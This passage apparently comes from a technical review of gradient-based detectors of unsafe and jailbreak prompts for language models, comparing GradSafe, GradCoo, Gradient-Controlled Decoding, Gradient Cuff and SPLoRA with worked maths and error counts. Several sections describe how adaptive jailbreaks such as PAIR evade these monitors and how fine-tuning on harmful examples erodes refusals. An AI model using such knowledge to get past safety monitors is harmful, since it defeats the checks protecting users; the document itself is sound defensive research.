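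*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a collection of harmless training prompts that look dangerous, and this collection may be a better source of safe references. It covers 18 types of prompt, including figures of speech, professional contexts, historical discussion and satire. It leaves out any prompt that the guard model WildGuard classifies as harmful or that the target model doesn't answer. Checking that the target model answers would be particularly useful for gradient references, since a harmless prompt that the model refuses may have the gradient of an unsafe one.

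### Selecting and updating references

Research on fine-tuning offers some evidence that choosing reference examples deliberately works better than choosing them at random. In *Two to Tango*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve a model's safety while training it on new tasks. They corrected the training steps using gradients from reference examples, each a prompt with a safe reply. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fixed random set gave a safety score of 80.8% (the share of comparisons won against ordinary fine-tuning), and drawing a new random set at intervals gave 81.7%. Choosing examples that the model handled poorly and that conflicted with the current task gave 88.0%. Using a tenth of the pool worked better than using all of it. These references constrain training, whereas GradSafe uses its references to classify prompts, but a similar comparison would be easy to run for GradSafe.

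An operator also has to respond to new attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial guard model that went through six rounds of updates. A round begins when the system confirms a new form of jailbreak or a category of harm that the guard doesn't yet cover. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also retrains a guard model when unfamiliar jailbreaks appear, and needed a median of two updates to block all the attacks in its test. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) is closer to a reference-based detector because it adds missed prompts to a store of examples. Its average detection rate reached 0.80 after 90 adversarial prompts.

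GradSafe could adopt the last approach with little extra compute, by taking the gradient of each missed prompt and selecting the slices again. However, it averages the gradients of all unsafe prompts into one reference. If the gradients for different kinds of harm were orthogonal and equally long, each one's cosine with the average would shrink as kinds were added, falling to 0.25, GradSafe's threshold for Llama-2, with 16 kinds. Real gradients overlap more than this, but the less they overlap, the more kinds of harm the reference prompts need to cover and the less well a single average represents each kind. Storing a separate reference for each kind and using the highest similarity would avoid this problem, though it would take more memory and give safe prompts more chances to match an unsafe reference.

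The only published attempt to update a gradient reference for a new type of attack did not help. Sheta and colleagues rebuilt their reference from multi-turn jailbreaks and tested it on 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations. Its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.78 for the original. The difference is equivalent to 12 of the 400 possible pairs of an attack and a harmless conversation, too few to show that the new reference was worse.

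## What cosine similarity, distance and magnitude each measure

A detector's verdict on a new prompt depends on both the reference prompts and how the detector compares the new prompt's gradient with the stored ones. GradSafe uses cosine similarity. Other detectors use the gradient's magnitude (its norm), and some compare gradients after taking absolute values. Distance could also be used. Despite their different names, these measures overlap, so combining two of them helps only if each provides information the other lacks.

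### Distance combines size and cosine similarity

Multiplying out the squared distance between two gradients a and b gives

|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2|a||b| cos(a, b)

The right-hand side contains only the two lengths and the cosine. If we know those three numbers, measuring the distance tells us nothing more.

Many methods first scale every gradient to length one. Then |a| = |b| = 1 and the identity becomes

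|a − b|² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

A cosine similarity of 1 gives a normalised distance of 0, a cosine of 0 gives 1.41, and a cosine of −1 gives 2. Distance always falls as cosine rises, so both measures rank prompts in the same order, and a detector that uses both is still relying on a single metric.

Over many slices, the average squared distance is 2 minus twice the average cosine, so both averages rank prompts the same way. The average unsquared distance also depends only on the cosines, but it weights them differently and can therefore rank prompts differently. For example, a prompt with cosines of 1 and 0 on two slices has an average distance of 0.71, while one with cosines of 0.5 and 0.5 has an average distance of 1, although both have an average cosine of 0.5.

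### Four gradients and one reference

Suppose the unsafe gradient reference on some slice is (3, −4), which has length 5. The table compares it with the gradients of four invented prompts.

| Gradient | Length | Cosine | Distance | Cosine after taking absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, −8) | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| (−3, 4) | 5 | −1 | 10 | 1 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 0.96 | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | −0.28 | 8 | 1 |

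A detector using cosine similarity would group (6, −8) and (4, −3) with the reference and leave out the other two. It would not detect that (6, −8) is twice as long as the reference.

By distance, (4, −3) is by far the closest to the reference. A cutoff of 2 would exclude (6, −8), even though it points in exactly the same direction as the reference. Doubling the unsafe gradient to (6, −8) puts it at distance 5, the same as a gradient of (0, 0). Tripling it to (9, −12) puts it at distance 10, the same as (−3, 4), which points the opposite way. Distance to a fixed reference therefore makes prompts with unusually large gradients look dissimilar even when the direction matches, which is a drawback for a detector if unsafe prompts tend to have large gradients.

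Taking absolute values turns the reference into (3, 4) and discards every sign, leaving only the pattern of large and small entries. All four gradients now look similar to the reference, and (4, −3), the nearest one by distance, has the lowest score. Ignoring signs could be useful if unsafe prompts affect the same parameters in different directions, but it also groups a gradient with its exact opposite.

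Taking absolute values also raises the scores of unrelated gradients. If the entries of two long vectors are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, their cosine is close to 0. Replacing each entry with its absolute value raises the cosine to about 2/π, or 0.64. A threshold such as GradSafe's 0.25 would then flag everything, so a detector that discards signs needs a much higher threshold or a second reference for comparison.

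### A shared direction

One advantage of distance over cosine similarity is that it doesn't change when the same vector is added to both gradients. Suppose one prompt's gradient is (0, 1) and another's is (0, −1), so their cosine is −1. If making "Sure" more likely also adds (3, 0) to every prompt's gradient, the two gradients become (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their distance is still 2, but their cosine rises to 0.8, even though the parts they don't share still point in opposite directions.

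Centring subtracts the average gradient before computing the cosine, which removes the part the gradients share. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used centred cosine similarity to compare batches of training data selected by different methods. When compared with batches chosen using full gradients, random batches had a similarity of about zero, and batches chosen using only the output matrix's gradient had a similarity of 0.29. A prompt detector would need a sample of ordinary traffic to estimate the average gradient. Centring could also remove useful signal. In Sheta and Masoudi's small trial on conversations, detection got worse when they removed the directions that harmless conversations share.

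### What size can tell

The gradient's magnitude is easiest to interpret for the output matrix. There the gradient is (p − e)hᵀ, where p − e is the prediction error and h is the model's representation of the text, so its magnitude is |p − e| × |h|. The first factor measures how unexpected "Sure" is. The table gives |p − e| when all the probability not on "Sure" is on one other word and when it is spread evenly over ten.

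| p("Sure") | Loss | Length of error, one other word | Length of error, ten other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.40 | 1.04 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1.41 | 1.05 |

Magnitude distinguishes prompts after which "Sure" is likely from those after which it is unlikely. It hardly changes as that probability falls below about 0.1, so it can't separate a hesitant refusal from a firm one, although the loss can. Magnitude also depends on whether the model has one likely alternative to "Sure" or many. For example, a model that refuses nearly every time with "I" produces a larger error than one with ten equally likely ways to begin a bedtime story.

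A large error doesn't have to come from a refusal. If the user asks for the capital of France in one word, the model will put nearly all its probability on "Paris", so the error for "Sure" will be about 1.41 even though the model is complying. The size of the error measures how unexpected "Sure" is, but not the reason.

A backward pass is also probably not worth running just to measure the size of the output matrix's gradient, since Zhang and colleagues compute that whole gradient from p and h, which are both available after the forward pass. A detector that only measures how unexpected "Sure" is could read the word's probability instead. Gradients in earlier layers may contain more information, but their size also depends on the weights and inputs along the backward path. In *LESSER*'s experiments, output-layer gradients and full gradients often ranked individual training examples differently.

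### What confounds size

Gradient magnitude depends partly on the reply used to compute the gradient. If a model usually starts its answers with "Certainly", then "Sure" is improbable even after harmless requests, and the gradients for those requests will be large. Another model may use "Sure" so often that the same requests produce small gradients. A magnitude threshold therefore has to be reset for each model and each reply.

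Wording also affects size, because it changes the loss. Yang and colleagues call this "magnitude bias", and it is why GradCoo rescales its gradients.

Reply length has the clearest effect on gradient norm. When the loss is an average over the tokens of a reply, its gradient is the average of the tokens' gradients, which partly cancel. If N token gradients have equal norms and are at right angles to one another, the norm of their average is smaller by a factor of √N. A reply of 16 tokens would then have a gradient norm a quarter that of a single token. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that longer examples had smaller gradient norms when selecting data for instruction tuning. The researchers first scored examples by dot product, which favoured short ones so strongly that the trained models performed markedly worse, and then switched to cosine similarity. The survey *Unifying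 Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes a theoretical result that the norm falls as a power of the sequence length.

GradSafe avoids most of this problem by pairing every prompt with the same short reply. The problem would return if someone compared gradients from training examples whose replies differ in length, or applied a size threshold set for the reply "Sure" to a full-sentence reply.

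Normalising a gradient removes the effect of conversation length on its magnitude but not on its direction. Sheta and Masoudi scored conversations by cosine similarity, using one to seven user messages at a time. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell steadily from 0.81 with one message to 0.74 with seven, probably because harmless messages turned the gradient away from the unsafe reference. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AUROC was close to chance throughout and did not decline in this way.

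### Dot product or cosine

The dot product of two gradients, a · b = |a||b| cos(a, b), depends on both their directions and their magnitudes. If a training step on one prompt subtracts η times its gradient a from the parameters, the loss on another prompt with gradient b changes by about −η(a · b). The dot product therefore estimates how much training on one prompt would reduce the loss on the other, while the cosine measures only how closely the gradients' directions match.

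In the earlier example, the dot products with (3, −4) are 50 for (6, −8), 24 for (4, −3), −7 for (3, 4) and −25 for (−3, 4). Here they rank the prompts in the same order as the cosine, but a long enough gradient can have a larger dot product than a better aligned one. For example, (30, 0) has a dot product of 90, although its cosine with the reference is 0.6.

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues tested which measure works better for finding similar examples. For each test input to a classifier, they retrieved the most similar training example and checked whether it belonged to the class the model had predicted. They also merged classes at random and checked whether the retrieved example belonged to the same original class (the "subclass") as the test input.

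| Measure | What it compares | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Dot product | Gradients | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine | Last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Squared distance | Last hidden layer | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Dot product | Last hidden layer | 0.579 | 0.284 |

Including magnitude by using the dot product made results much worse, probably because a few training examples with very large gradients score highly against many different inputs. Distance did almost as well as cosine similarity on hidden layers, but Hanawa and colleagues did not test it on gradients, where magnitudes may vary more. The classifiers were also much simpler than chat models, and the task did not involve safety. The results are a good reason to start with cosine similarity, but magnitude might still help as a separate measure.

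### Gradient Cuff: a detector built on size

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) detects jailbreaks using the size of a gradient and ignores its direction. It computes its loss from ten replies that the model writes to the prompt, instead of pairing the prompt with "Sure". This refusal loss is the share of replies without a refusal phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", so despite its name it is high when the model complies.

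Detection takes two steps:

1. Reject the prompt if the refusal loss is below 0.5, meaning that the model refused more than half the time.
2. Otherwise, estimate the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to the prompt's token embeddings (the lists of numbers that enter the model), and reject the prompt if its norm is above a threshold.

Keyword matching has no slope, so backpropagation can't supply this gradient. Hu and colleagues estimate it by adding a small random vector to every embedding and generating ten more replies. With f for the refusal loss, x for the embeddings, uᵢ for the random vectors and μ = 0.02 for the size of the nudge, the estimate is

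g = Σ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] uᵢ

The method uses ten random vectors, so a prompt that reaches the second step requires up to 110 replies. Generating the replies in batches reduces the delay, but the method still needs far more computation than GradSafe's single forward and backward pass.

The second step works because many jailbreaks stop working after a nudge. Suppose a jailbreak gets nine compliant replies out of ten before a nudge and three after. The refusal loss falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and dividing the change by 0.02 gives a slope of −30. A harmless question that gets ten compliant replies both times has a slope of 0. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) plots this difference for Vicuna-7B. After a nudge, the share of compliant replies stays near 1 for harmless prompts but drops quickly for jailbreaks.

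Random variation in the replies can also enlarge the estimate. If a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time regardless of the nudge, the refusal rates in two sets of ten replies will typically differ by about 0.2, which the formula converts to a slope of 10. The norm may therefore measure how inconsistently the model refuses, as well as how sensitive it is to small changes in the input. Both may be signs of a jailbreak, but a borderline harmless question could also produce them.

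Hu and colleagues used six kinds of jailbreak to test how much the second step contributes. They set the full version's threshold to keep false alarms below 5% on a separate set of harmless prompts.

| Model | Steps used | Jailbreaks rejected | Harmless prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | First only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | Both | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | First only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
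| Vicuna 7B | Both | 74.3% | 3.4% |

The norm helps most with Vicuna, which refuses few of the jailbreaks on its own. The second step catches prompts that the model would usually answer, many of which GradSafe misses. Attackers can adapt, though. When the researchers tailored PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt, to Gradient Cuff, the share rejected with Vicuna fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. For the other attacks and models they tested this way, it fell by about 5 points at most.

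Gradient Cuff doesn't identify safety-critical parameters in either sense. It never computes a gradient for the model's weights, and the norm reduces its gradient estimate to a single number. Token Highlighter, a later method that Chen also describes, uses gradient size to locate tokens in the prompt rather than parameters. It pairs the prompt with "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." and computes the norm of the gradient for each token's embedding. It then shrinks the embeddings with the largest gradient norms before the model answers.

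### SPLoRA: a distance between weights

Researchers can also use distance to compare weights. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find layers that have drifted from a model's safety training during fine-tuning. Its method, SPLoRA, applies to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small update for each layer.

For each layer, SPLoRA subtracts the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's weights. The difference, M, represents what alignment changed. SPLoRA then projects the LoRA update Δ onto the space that M spans, which keeps only the part of the update that lies within that space, and measures the distance between the update and its projection:

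d = |Δ − PΔ|

A large distance means much of the update lies outside the alignment space. SPLoRA removes the updates of the ten layers with the largest distances. Before ranking the layers, it subtracts the average distance and rescales the result, but in the formula Ao and colleagues give, these adjustments are the same for every layer, so they can't change the ranking.

An earlier method, Safe LoRA, compares the update and its projection by cosine similarity instead. For an exact projection, the two measures are related by

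d = |Δ| √(1 − cos²)

so distance again adds only size. Suppose one layer's update has length 10 and a cosine of 0.95 with its projection, while another's has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5. The distances are 3.12 and 0.87. SPLoRA would remove the first update, which has moved further in absolute terms, while Safe LoRA would select the second, which is worse aligned but small. For weights, size is a sensible thing to include because a tiny update can do little damage whatever its direction.

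To compare the measures directly, Ao and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the selected updates with their projections, as Safe LoRA does. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate here is the share of harmful requests that get a reply without a refusal phrase.

| Model | Unprotected | Layers chosen by cosine | Layers chosen by distance |
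|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 25.3% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.2 1B Instruct | 22.5% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 23.5% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 70.5% | 33.6% | 29.7% |

Distance did slightly better each time. Ao and colleagues give the formula for an exact projection. If M is square and has full rank, as a difference between two large weight matrices normally would, that projection leaves every update unchanged, so all the distances are zero. The working version presumably uses an approximation.

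### Ways to join measures

Normalised distance gives the same information as cosine similarity, so a joint-metric method needs another source of information, such as magnitude, a safe reference or a second fixed reply. The resulting scores can be combined in several ways. The table applies three of them to invented prompts, with magnitude scaled from 0 to 1.

| Prompt | Cosine | Size | Average of the two | Both above 0.5? | Either above 0.8? |
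|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | No | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 | No | Yes |

The average is the simplest weighted sum. A high score on one measure can make up for a low score on the other, so prompt C comes first despite its low cosine. A weighted sum requires choosing the weights and putting the measures on comparable scales, because raw gradient norms have no upper limit and could outweigh a cosine.

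Requiring both scores to pass a threshold reduces false alarms but also recall. If each measure catches 90% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent, the joint rule catches 81% and wrongly flags 1%. If they make the same errors, the joint rule performs the same as either measure alone. Chiniya and colleagues use this kind of rule with scores for "Sure" and "Sorry". These scores come from the same model and prompt, so they are unlikely to be independent. Flagging a prompt when either score passes raises both recall and false alarms. Gradient Cuff uses this second kind of rule, rejecting a prompt if either of its steps does.

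A ratio compares two similarities, as in Yang and colleagues' GradCoo, where s_u is the similarity to the unsafe reference and s_s the similarity to the safe one:

score = s_u / (s_u + s_s)

If the similarities are dot products, doubling the new prompt's gradient doubles both and leaves the ratio of one to their sum unchanged, so the score is independent of the gradient's magnitude without computing a cosine. The ratio also doesn't show whether the prompt resembles either reference. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 give a score of 0.6, and so do 0.09 and 0.06. With signed similarities, the ratio can be undefined, because values such as 0.5 and −0.5 add up to zero. GradCoo avoids this by taking absolute values first.

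Taking a ratio or difference doesn't necessarily improve a score. Sheta and Masoudi tried to correct each conversation's score for its context by subtracting a baseline or dividing by it. AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 with subtraction and 0.68 with division, apparently because the baseline contained some of the unsafe signal. Subtracting a projection instead gave 0.72.

The remaining option is to give the measures to a classifier as separate features. A flexible classifier can learn rules that a weighted sum can't express, such as "flag a large gradient only if its direction is suspicious". GradSafe-Adapt uses a classifier, but all its features are cosines, which don't measure the gradient's size. Adding each slice's norm would double its inputs to about 400,000. ToxicChat has only 5,083 training prompts, so it would be safer to start with a single overall norm or one per layer.

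## Joint measures compared with cosine similarity alone

Two published detectors combine several gradient comparisons and report results on XSTest and ToxicChat, the same test sets as GradSafe. GradCoo compares each prompt with a safe and an unsafe reference and ignores the signs of the gradient entries. Gradient-Controlled Decoding (GCD) scores each prompt once with the reply "Sure" and once with the reply "Sorry". GradCoo ranks prompts slightly better than GradSafe on both test sets, while GCD makes fewer errors than GradSafe on XSTest but more on ToxicChat. Both detectors differ from GradSafe in several ways, so neither result shows that combining measures caused the difference.

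Nobody appears to have published a detector that combines cosine similarity with the Euclidean distance between gradients. The distance depends only on the cosine and the lengths of the two gradients, so it would give such a detector information only about the lengths beyond what the cosine already provides.

### How GradCoo scores a prompt

Yang and colleagues kept GradSafe's four reference prompts, the reply "Sure" and, for the main experiment, Llama-2 7B Chat. The scoring is new:

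1. Average the gradients of the two unsafe prompts to get an unsafe reference, and those of the two safe prompts to get a safe reference.
2. Split both references by component, so that each attention head and each MLP has its own piece.
3. Divide the entries of each piece by their standard deviation, then take absolute values.
4. Compute the new prompt's gradient and treat it in the same way.
5. For each component, take the dot product of the new piece with the unsafe reference (s_u) and with the safe reference (s_s), and compute s_u / (s_u + s_s).
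6. Average these ratios over all components and flag the prompt if the average is above a threshold.

The table follows one invented component with four entries.

| | Gradient | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reference | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (1.34, 1.34, 0.45, 0.45) |
| Safe reference | (1, −1, 3, −3) | (0.45, 0.45, 1.34, 1.34) |
| New prompt | (−6, 6, 2, −2) | (1.34, 1.34, 0.45, 0.45) |

The dot products are 4.0 with the unsafe reference and 2.4 with the safe one, so the component's score is 4.0 / 6.4 = 0.625, on the unsafe side of 0.5. The ordinary cosine between the new gradient and the unsafe reference is −0.8, so under GradSafe this component would be strong evidence that the prompt is safe.

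Step 3 makes GradCoo similar to a cosine method. If the entries of a piece average about zero, dividing by their standard deviation gives every piece of N entries a length of √N. The dot product is then N times the cosine similarity of the absolute values, and the N cancels in the ratio, so GradCoo doesn't use the overall size of a gradient. Unlike GradSafe, it compares absolute values, uses a safe reference as well as an unsafe one, and keeps every component.

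The scores also fall in a narrow range. Unrelated gradients with normally distributed entries have an unsigned cosine of about 0.64, so a component that matched the unsafe reference perfectly and was unrelated to the safe one would score only 1 / 1.64 = 0.61. The reverse case would score 0.39. The method relies on small shifts that add up over 1,056 components.

Yang and colleagues discard the signs of gradient entries to remove "directional bias". They argue that cosine similarity can group an unsafe prompt with the safe reference because their signs agree, even though the prompt's gradient has large and small entries in the same places as the unsafe reference. This could happen because a sign change in one error entry can reverse a whole row of the gradient. But GradSafe's selection favours slices on which the sign differs between safe and unsafe prompts, so these sign changes could be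 noise or signal.

As described, GradCoo also doesn't completely remove the influence of signs, because it averages the signed gradients of the two unsafe prompts before taking absolute values. If one gradient has 2 in some position and the other has −2, the reference has 0 there, although both entries are large. Taking absolute values before averaging would avoid this.

### GradCoo's results

The main comparison with GradSafe uses the same model, reference prompts and test sets.

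| Test set | Detector | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.707 |
| ToxicChat | GradCoo | 0.789 | 0.714 | 0.779 | 0.745 |
| XSTest | GradSafe | 0.936 | 0.856 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| XSTest | GradCoo | 0.955 | 0.889 | 0.925 | 0.907 |

AUPRC is the fairer measure here because it doesn't depend on a threshold, and Yang and colleagues don't say what threshold they used or how they chose it. GradCoo's AUPRC lead is 0.034 on ToxicChat and 0.019 on XSTest. Yang and colleagues copied GradSafe's figures from Xie and colleagues instead of rerunning it, but this probably had little effect on the comparison. GradSafe seems to reproduce well, since Chiniya and colleagues report ToxicChat figures that differ from the originals by about one prompt in each count.

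GradCoo's lead over GradSafe on XSTest, 0.019 AUPRC, is small compared with other sources of variation. Drawing different pairs of unsafe reference prompts changes GradSafe's AUPRC by a standard deviation of 0.042, more than twice the lead. Changing GradCoo's reply from "Sure" to the longest sentence tested lowers its AUPRC to 0.940, almost level with GradSafe. However, GradCoo's results hardly depend on the reference prompts, while GradSafe's published pair did better than its average pair, so an operator who picked new references at random might see a larger gap.

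GradCoo also worked with two other models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-It. Asking Llama-2 and these two models directly whether each XSTest prompt was safe gave F1 scores between 61.5% and 76.0%, and GradCoo raised them by 11 to 33 points. A detector that flagged every prompt would also score 61.5%. More importantly, the baseline doesn't use gradients, so the experiment doesn't show whether GradCoo beats plain cosine similarity on these models. Running GradSafe on Qwen would have been especially useful, since GradSafe scored close to chance with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Sheta and Masoudi's tests on conversations.

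GradCoo needs more storage than GradSafe to achieve its accuracy. It stores both references for every parameter in the layers, which is about 13 billion numbers for Llama-2 7B, or 26 GB at two bytes each. GradSafe's stored slices contain about 820 million numbers.

### What the ablation can show

Yang and colleagues tested which steps matter by removing the scaling, the absolute values or both, and evaluating each version on XSTest, where random guessing gives an AUPRC of 0.44.

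| Version | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GradCoo | 0.955 | 0.889 | 0.925 | 0.907 |
| Without scaling | 0.571 | 0.607 | 0.786 | 0.685 |
| Without absolute values | 0.575 | 0.633 | 0.749 | 0.685 |
| Without either | 0.585 | 0.640 | 0.738 | 0.685 |

They conclude that removing both biases is critical. The formula suggests a simpler explanation for absolute values, since the ratio s_u / (s_u + s_s) only makes sense when both similarities are positive. The table compares this ratio with a plain difference when the similarities are signed.

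| Similarity to unsafe | Similarity to safe | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | −5 | 1.1 |
| −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.75 | −0.4 |

The prompt in the third row is slightly further from the safe reference than the one in the second, so its score should be slightly more unsafe, but it falls from 5 to −5. In the last two rows, both similarities are negative and the ratio ranks the prompts in the wrong order. A single component can also dominate the average. For example, similarities of 0.5 and −0.501 give a ratio of −500, which lowers the average over 1,056 components by 0.47. A detector with this flaw would perform badly no matter how informative the signs were.

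GradSafe is direct evidence that the signs of the cosines are informative, because it uses signed cosines with the same model and reference prompts and reaches 0.936 on the same test. A better ablation would keep the signs and replace the ratio with the difference s_u − s_s, which works for negative values. If that version scored close to 0.955, the safe reference would probably explain GradCoo's lead, whereas a score close to 0.936 would make the absolute values the more likely cause.

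The collapse without scaling is harder to explain. With absolute values, every similarity is positive, so leaving out the scaling multiplies a component's s_u by one constant for all prompts and its s_s by another. The component still ranks the prompts in the same order, but its influence on the average can change. Suppose s_u is 1.2 times s_s for one prompt and 0.8 times for another, which gives scores of 0.55 and 0.44. Without scaling, an unsafe reference 100 times larger would change these to 0.992 and 0.988, which are much closer together.

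Uneven weighting of this kind might reduce accuracy somewhat, but a fall of 0.384 is surprising. The scaling may do more than described, for example by subtracting the mean or treating each matrix within a component separately. A numerical fault could also explain the fall, since products of very small gradient entries can round to zero in 16-bit arithmetic.

XSTest has 200 unsafe questions, so recall should be a multiple of 0.005. This holds for the full method but not for any of the three ablated versions. Their recalls may be averages over several runs, or may come from a different set of prompts.

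SafeQuant, the detector by Padakandla and colleagues, also discards signs, which supports the weaker claim that a detector can work without them. But SafeQuant trains a classifier on labelled prompts, so its results don't show whether a few-shot method should discard signs too.

### Gradient-Controlled Decoding

GCD keeps GradSafe's signed cosine similarity and adds a second reply. Chiniya and colleagues describe the detection and the response to it as one system:

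1. Pair the new prompt with "Sure" and compute its gradient, then do the same with "Sorry".
2. For each reply, average the cosine similarities to the unsafe reference for that reply over the selected slices.
3. Flag the prompt only if both averages are above their thresholds.
4. If the prompt is flagged, write a refusal opening such as "Sorry, I can't" into the reply and let the model continue from there. Otherwise, let the model answer as usual.

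The forced opening ensures that the reply to a flagged prompt always starts with a refusal, whatever the sampling settings. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts the detector misses or the rest of the reply. Qi and colleagues found that a forced refusal opening made harmful answers rare but not impossible, even in a pretrained model.

The extra protection is small for a model that already refuses. Chiniya and colleagues note that Llama-2 refuses their ToxicChat examples without help, but they see the guarantee as useful if later fine-tuning weakens its refusals. They don't test whether fine-tuning that removes refusal also removes the signal that triggers the forced opening. It could, because GradSafe's detector barely worked on the pretrained Llama-2.

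The paper reports a small delay of 13 to 18 milliseconds. The average time to the first token rose from 86.6 to 99.9 milliseconds with Llama-2 7B, from 101.3 to 119.1 with Mixtral 8x7B and from 80.3 to 94.5 with Qwen-2 7B. These increases are surprisingly small, because the method needs two gradients and a backward pass usually takes about as long as a forward pass. The paper doesn't break down the timings, so it isn't clear whether they include the whole gradient computation.

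### Counting the errors

The difference between these detectors amounts to only a few prompts, which can be hard to see from precision and recall. The counts below come from the published rates and the test set sizes.

| Test set | Detector | Unsafe prompts missed | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (450 prompts) | GradSafe | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| XSTest | GradCoo | 15 | 23 | 38 |
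| XSTest | GCD | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| ToxicChat (5,083 prompts) | GradSafe | 122 | 80 | 202 |
| ToxicChat | GradCoo | 81 | 114 | 195 |
| ToxicChat | GCD | 100 | 129 | 229 |

For comparison, a detector that never flagged anything would make 200 errors on XSTest and 366 on ToxicChat. Xie and colleagues tested a late 2023 version of GPT-4 by asking it about each prompt, and it made about 33 errors on XSTest, the same as GCD.

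On XSTest, both joint methods give fewer false alarms than GradSafe but miss more unsafe questions. On ToxicChat, both catch more unsafe requests but give more false alarms. Raising or lowering GradSafe's threshold would produce the same kinds of trade-off, so the counts alone don't show that either method separates safe from unsafe prompts better than GradSafe. GradCoo's higher AUPRC is evidence that GradCoo separates them better. Chiniya and colleagues report no AUPRC for the combined rule, perhaps because it has two thresholds. They could have calculated one by subtracting each threshold from its score and ranking prompts by the smaller result.

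The differences in total errors on XSTest could also be due to chance. When two detectors judge the same prompts, only the prompts that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Going from GradSafe to GCD corrects at least 17 false alarms and adds at least 8 misses. If each of these 25 changes were equally likely to favour either detector, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. For GradSafe and GradCoo, the split is 9 to 5, and one at least that uneven would happen about 42% of the time. Further disagreements that cancel out in the totals would weaken the evidence more. The ToxicChat totals for GradSafe and GradCoo are no more decisive, at 41 extra catches against 34 extra false alarms.

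Chiniya and colleagues summarise their results on three test sets as a 52% cut in false positives for GCD compared with GradSafe, at comparable recall. The cut comes from XSTest, where false positives fall from 32 to 15 and recall falls from 95% to 91%. On ToxicChat, false positives rise by 63%, from 79 in their figures for GradSafe to 129 for GCD. The third set, AdvBench, contains 520 harmful requests and no safe ones, so no detector can produce a false positive on it. GCD missed one of those requests and GradSafe missed four.

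The reported "FP%" divides false positives by all prompts, so it understates the false-alarm rate on XSTest. GradSafe flagged 12.8% of the safe questions (reported as 7.11%), and GCD flagged 6% (reported as 3.33%). The denominator matters less on ToxicChat, where nearly all prompts are safe. There, GradSafe flagged 1.7% of safe requests and GCD flagged 2.7%.

### What a second reply can and can't add

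Chiniya and colleagues credit the second reply with catching prompts that GradSafe misses, such as the question about whittling a knife to kill a sister. This explanation is doubtful because GCD's rule requires a second score to pass, which can only remove flags. If the "Sure" score and its threshold stayed the same, GCD could not flag any prompt that GradSafe missed, so its recall on ToxicChat could not have risen from 66% to 73%.

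Something other than the second condition must therefore have changed. GCD averages over ten unsafe reference prompts instead of two, and it also uses ten safe prompts to select slices. It selects slices using both "Sure" and "Sorry", so "Sorry" could have indirectly influenced the "Sure" score. The thresholds may also differ, but on ToxicChat the best threshold for "Sure" was near 0.25, the value GradSafe uses (the best for "Sorry" was near 0.40). The new references and slices are therefore the likelier cause of the extra detections.

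Tuning should have given GCD an advantage, but its F1 on ToxicChat is 69.9%, below GradSafe's 70.6% in the same table. With the same references and slices, a well-tuned joint rule can't do worse than "Sure" alone on the tuning data, because one could set the "Sorry" threshold so low that every prompt passes it. Either the researchers tuned the two thresholds separately, or the new references and slices are worse for ToxicChat than GradSafe's.

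The two scores may also contain much the same information. Xie and colleagues found that GradSafe works almost as well with "I'm sorry" as with "Sure". If each score wrongly flagged 12.8% of XSTest's 250 safe questions and their errors were independent, a rule that required both would flag about four questions, but GCD flagged 15. The comparison is rough because the "Sorry" score may have a different error rate, but it suggests that the two scores often err on the same questions. Consistent with this, both detectors flag harmless questions about shooting a bow and arrow and getting hold of scissors in the published examples.

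*Grad Detect* found something similar in a different task, detecting false answers. It compares gradients layer by layer with stored references and trains a classifier on the cosine similarities. The paper tested twelve combinations of reference reply (affirming or refusing), training example reply (affirming or refusing), and three kinds of reference. All twelve were about equally accurate, even when the reference and the example used opposite replies. A second reply doesn't seem to change much in this task, though the experiment swapped replies instead of requiring two scores to pass.

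### Figures that come from different tests

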